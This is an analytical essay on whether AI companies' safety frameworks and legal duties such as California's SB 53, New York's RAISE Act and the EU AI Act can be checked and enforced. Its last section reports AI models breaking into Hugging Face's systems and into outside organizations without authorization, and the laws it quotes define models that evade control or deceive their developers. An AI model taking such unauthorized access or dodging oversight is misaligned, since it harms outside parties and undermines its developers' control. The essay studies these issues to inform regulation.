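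The vagueness of "mass surveillance" seems to have mattered much less here than in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because recording the calls of a large part of a population is mass surveillance on almost any definition. But Microsoft promises not to read its customers' data, so it could not see the activity its rule prohibited, and the first review's finding of "no evidence" did little to show that the rule had been followed.

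In the second review, Microsoft again worked without reading the data. It used its own business records, which showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and which AI services it had bought. Microsoft had these records all along, but learned which ones mattered only from the press report. It could have added a rule based on such records, for example that an intelligence agency must explain any storage above a certain size. An agency might lie, but the rule would have given Microsoft a reason to ask about the storage before the press report.

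### Twelve frameworks graded on 65 criteria

Safety frameworks should be easier to check, because they state what the company itself promises to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) examines how much those promises commit companies to by grading the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions, with each of these four areas counting for a quarter of the total.

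Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median across the twelve frameworks was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework combining the best passage on each criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

Definitions of acceptable risk were among the weakest parts of the safety frameworks. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Meta did best at describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind scored 10% on the same criterion because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. OpenAI puts numbers on severe harm but does not say what probability of it would be unacceptable. An outsider who learned that a model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing thousands of deaths could not tell from the framework whether OpenAI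 should release it.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and none scored above 10% on numerical standards for safeguards against misuse. The second result is a little surprising because xAI sets a numerical limit on answers to restricted queries. Stelling and colleagues may have classed that limit as a measure of risk instead, but another grader could reasonably have given xAI a higher score.

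They also found that some wording had become harder to check. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had covered AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version dropped the example and compared the acceleration with "historical rates". An outsider with good data could have tested whether the rate had doubled, but has no clear way to test whether it has accelerated "substantially". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments, including one about giving outside testers access, so it could now give them no access without breaking that commitment.

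The study grades text, so a company can score well and still act badly. It gave xAI 75% for committing to publish its risk assessments, one of the highest scores on that criterion. But it also notes that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and tests), despite having promised to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company that tests carefully but writes little about it would score badly.

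A company could also set a clear threshold far too high and still score well, because the criteria mostly concern whether a framework includes a given element. SaferAI, the organization behind the study, disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. This is a potential conflict of interest, though there is no sign that it affected the scores, and SaferAI published its reasons for all 780. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

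Grading developers' conduct would take much more access. METR had that access when it studied the pace of research at Anthropic, but readers of its public report could not see most of the evidence.

Anyone can check whether a company did something on time, which is one of the few checks that don't require inside access. But seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on saying how often they would test their models. Anthropic scored 100% because its policy set intervals in both time and computing power. If a policy sets no interval, outsiders can't tell whether a company that hasn't tested a model for a year is late.

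### When a safety report is due

Many commitments to publish safety results apply when a company releases a frontier model. Outsiders can check the launch date, but whether a commitment applies can depend on how the company describes the model or the launch. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each relied on such a description when they launched a model without a safety report.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It told TechCrunch that the launch was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Paying subscribers could use the model immediately, and free users got access within days. Google published a short model card in mid-April and a fuller one, with results from tests for dangerous capabilities, later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments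 it had made in Seoul.

It would be better to require a report as soon as anyone other than staff and contracted testers can use a model, which an outsider could check by opening an account. Google had a reasonable argument for waiting, because an experimental model may change within weeks and a report on the first version would soon be out of date. But the risk depends on what the model can do and who can use it, not on how finished it is, and a criminal can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

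OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get its own system card, OpenAI's name for a safety report, because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI could point out that GPT-4.1 was less capable overall than its o3 model, which it released with a system card two days later. If o3 was below a danger threshold, GPT-4.1 probably was too.

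This is a good argument about dangerous capabilities but a poor one about safeguards, because a weaker model may be easier to trick or more willing to give harmful advice. A developer could not learn from o3's system card whether this was true of GPT-4.1. "Frontier" is also a relative term. If it means better than the company's best existing model, a company could release several quite powerful models without a report, as long as each was slightly weaker than one it already had. If it means anything near the best in the industry, GPT-4.1 arguably qualified. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim without knowing which meaning it intended.

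Google and OpenAI now publish more. Google published a model card and a report under its safety framework in November 2025, the month it launched Gemini 3 Pro, while the model was still officially a preview. Its 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is much longer. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and for GPT-5.3-Codex, which, like GPT-4.1, was aimed mainly at programmers. xAI eventually published a report on Grok 4, then one on Grok 4.1.

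These are mostly important models that the companies wanted to promote, so they do not show how a company would treat another model like GPT-4.1. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", which leaves OpenAI to decide which deployments are major. California law now requires reports in some cases, regardless of what a company calls its model.

Even a clear definition of release would leave out models that a company uses only internally. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was unreleased, so a duty to report at launch would not yet have applied to it. A company could instead promise a report within a fixed time after its staff begin using a model widely. Outsiders would have trouble checking when that use began, because they usually don't learn that an internal model exists until the company tells them or something goes wrong.

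## When a commitment can be enforced in law

When Google launched a model without a safety report in 2025, the parliamentarians who objected could only write a letter. Since January 1, 2026, California's attorney general has been able to ask a court to fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. The attorney general must prove the breach, which is much easier if the framework sets specific dates and numbers than if it promises "appropriate" measures.

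### California's Senate Bill 53

Most duties in California's SB 53 (2025) apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

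- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and losses in share value.

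These causes narrow the definition at least as much as the numbers do. If a hacker approves every step of an attack that a model planned, the attack has human oversight, so it probably falls outside the definition even if it costs $5 billion. OpenAI's framework would count that kind of help towards its "High" level.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

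- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

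The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company violates the law if it fails to comply with its framework, and the law has no exception for honest mistakes about what the framework requires. A company also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

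This difference could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading of the clause, good faith might excuse OpenAI's statements about its safeguards, but it would not excuse leaving the safeguards out. The court would also be the first outside body with the power to decide what the clause meant.

The law does little to make companies write clauses that a court could apply. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". A framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but a vague approach meets this requirement. If Anthropic still promised to test every three months, finishing three days late would now be a violation, though the penalty would presumably be small. The same delay would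 not be a violation for a company that had promised to test "regularly".

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the companies and models it covers, and must consider whether outsiders can verify those definitions. The law does not require a similar review of its definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

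New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different definition of harm and much larger fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts the original threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

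The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, after they determine that one has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

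Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". But the amendment also removed the best provision on specificity in the New York State Senate's original bill, which required companies to write their safety protocols in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. The final version requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects that California's law covers. That is somewhat stricter than California's wording, but a long description can still be impossible to check. The state office that administers the law can make further rules, so it could restore some of the old requirement.

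### The EU's broader definitions

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. Its *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must result from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". This definition could include mass persuasion and emotional dependence, which California's three causes leave out.

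The Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that companies have widely criticized them. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the definition for other AI systems but does not cover reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk.

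The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds some of the missing precision. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories promise an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. They must also give the Commission's AI Office their safety reports on new models, with only the redactions that national security law requires. California lets companies remove evidence from their published documents to protect trade secrets, but under the code the AI Office can see that evidence.

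### A $300 million cyberattack under the three laws

Suppose that in February 2027 a criminal gives a frontier model a general instruction to extort money from a payments company with customers in California, New York and Germany. The model breaks in and encrypts the company's records without further supervision. Nobody is hurt, and the company restores service after nine days, but the attack costs it $300 million. The table shows what the model's developer would have to do.

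| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the attack? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Deadline for any report | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; five days under the Code |
| Other duties | Follow its own framework; make no misleading statements about it | The same | Under the Code, investigate the causes and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
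| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The attack is the kind the two American laws cover, since the model acted without oversight, but the damage falls below their $1 billion threshold. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk still materialized, because the attack might easily have cost more than $1 billion and the victim was lucky. The more natural reading is that the definition requires the catastrophe itself. If the model carried out four such attacks in a month, the damage would reach $1.2 billion, but the developer could treat them as four separate incidents and still report none.

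In the EU, the developer might argue that lost business is not "harm to property", a term the Act does not define. The Code mentions cyberattacks, but the Act's definitions prevail over it. The Act's list of serious incidents does not include a cybersecurity breach as such. The argument would be risky to rely on, and would probably fail if the attack destroyed valuable records. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million for an intentional or negligent infringement. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine.

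The EU will therefore receive reports of many more incidents than the American states, including some from which it learns very little. A narrower definition avoids that paperwork, but California would not have to be told about a $300 million attack that might be a rehearsal for a larger one. Setting a lower threshold for reporting an incident than for defining a catastrophe would fix this.

### Consumer protection and securities law

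Older laws can apply to promises a company makes outside the framework it publishes for regulators, such as those in a usage policy or an advertisement. Liability under these laws mostly depends on whether a statement misled somebody, so a specific claim is easier to challenge than a general one.

The pest-control company Orkin sold termite treatments in the 1960s and 1970s with a lifetime guarantee, which customers could keep by paying a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it raised the fee for about 207,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission ruled that this was an unfair practice, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1988. Anyone could check whether Orkin had kept its promise by comparing two bills. A published safety framework is harder to enforce in this way because customers don't usually sign it or pay for it.

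General aspirations carry less legal risk for a company, but they still carry some. The environmental group Earth Island Institute sued Coca-Cola in Washington, D.C., over its sustainability claims, and a judge dismissed the case in 2022 largely because the claims were aspirational. An appeals court revived it in 2024 because a consumer could read a series of aspirations as a description of what the company was already doing. The court did not decide whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone.

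In California, a private person who sues under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the conduct. Few ChatGPT subscribers could show that they subscribed because of a clause in the Preparedness Framework. State attorneys general do not have to prove such a loss, which is one reason the states' lawsuit against OpenAI over its safety claims could matter more than customers' suits.

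Courts applying securities law, which protects investors, have been fairly tolerant of corporate ideals. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after violating the company's code of conduct. Shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code, but the federal appeals court that covers California rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that a code of conduct is aspirational and does not imply that everyone obeys it. A federal court was less tolerant of safety claims by Massey Energy, a coal company, which included published accident rates. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, investors alleged that the rates were false, and the court let their case proceed in 2012.

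An AI company's statement that it takes safety seriously resembles Hewlett-Packard's code, while a statement that a model passed a named test, or that the company applied a named safeguard before release, is more like Massey's accident rates.

Investors can also sue over a warning that presents an existing problem as only a possibility. In 2021 the same California appeals court let a case proceed against Google's parent company, Alphabet. The company had told investors that privacy failures could happen when it had allegedly already discovered one. The ruling encourages corrections like the one Anthropic made to its share filing in November, when it disclosed that it had in the past recognized only afterward that its research had accelerated.

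### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for leaving it out, its lawyers will tend to recommend fewer promises and weaker wording. Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, debated a version of this worry. One argued that penalties for false statements do more good than harm as long as the law also forces companies to discuss catastrophic risk in enough detail. Another replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject. I think the first reader is right, and that the clause New York deleted was important because, without a required minimum of detail, a company takes the least legal risk by publishing an uninformative framework.

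Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause looks like an example. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not apply the safeguards a model required. *Time* reported that the new version promised to delay development only if the company's leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Both conditions depend on the leaders' judgment, so a court would find the new promise much harder to apply.

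However, Anthropic's reasons had little to do with legal liability. It argued that pausing while less careful developers continued would let them set the pace and leave Anthropic less able to do useful safety research. It also said that companies could not meet some requirements for more dangerous models without coordination, and that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

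Competition seems to explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause better than California's law does. A pause of even a few weeks could cost Anthropic far more than the $1 million fine, so a company that cared only about money would keep the popular promise, break it when necessary and pay the fine. Anthropic had already introduced a separate document to comply with SB 53. And companies were loosening their wording before the law took effect, as when Google DeepMind removed the doubling example from its research threshold.

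Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents for regulators, which is stronger evidence that companies respond to enforcement. OpenAI says it wrote its document to meet legal requirements, and Anthropic wants to keep a voluntary policy that can go beyond the law. Those reasons are sensible, since a company that could be fined for every ambition it failed to meet might stop publishing its ambitions.

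But the arrangement also leaves some of the most important promises in documents that are harder to enforce. Anthropic's threshold for doubled research progress, which the company said in November it had met, is in its voluntary policy. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the "Critical" level is in its Preparedness Framework. If only the compliance documents count under SB 53, the attorney general could not fine either company just for breaking those promises.

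A company may not be able to choose which document counts as its framework under SB 53. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also fits both voluntary policies. It also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. A company that kept advertising a promise it had privately abandoned could therefore break the law even if the promise itself was not binding.

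SB 53 makes it easier to see when a company weakens its commitments. A company that materially changes the safety framework it publishes under the law must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law could also require companies to mark which of their safety promises they accept as binding. They might mark very few, but customers and investors would know which ones.

### Research, internal use and the EU inquiries

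The EU's powers over general-purpose models may soon get their first real test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

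Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. These exclusions are meant to let scientists experiment without first meeting rules written for products. A laboratory that had to treat each prototype as a product would probably test less.

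The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape fits the Act's definition of such testing poorly. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. Hugging Face's servers were outside a laboratory or simulation, but OpenAI did not intend to test anything on them.

The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had already released it. If it was already on sale in the EU, the testing did not take place "prior to" its release. The argument fails for the more capable unreleased model that took part, so the Act might cover only part of the break-in. Stanciuc's account also includes the possibility that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts have questioned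 whether the Act covers this.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reads the exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, including internal deployment. On this reading, a developer could not avoid the Act by giving a model only to its own staff. However, under the Act, a company puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is "in the Union" and for the system's intended purpose. That would cover engineers in Dublin who use an internal coding model more clearly than it would cover a security test on servers in the United States.

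The Code of Practice may help, because signatories promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which on an ordinary reading includes development. But the Commission can issue fines only for breaches of the Act, and the Code cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts.

California's law explicitly requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and to send the state regular confidential summaries. But they must report an escape that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage only if the model deceived its developer in the way the law describes. An unreleased model could therefore break into a company's servers and cause $300 million in damage without its developer having a clear duty to report it in either California or the EU. Lawmakers could close this gap with a narrow rule requiring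 developers to report whenever one of their models enters an outside system without permission, regardless of whether the model is on sale or how much damage it does.
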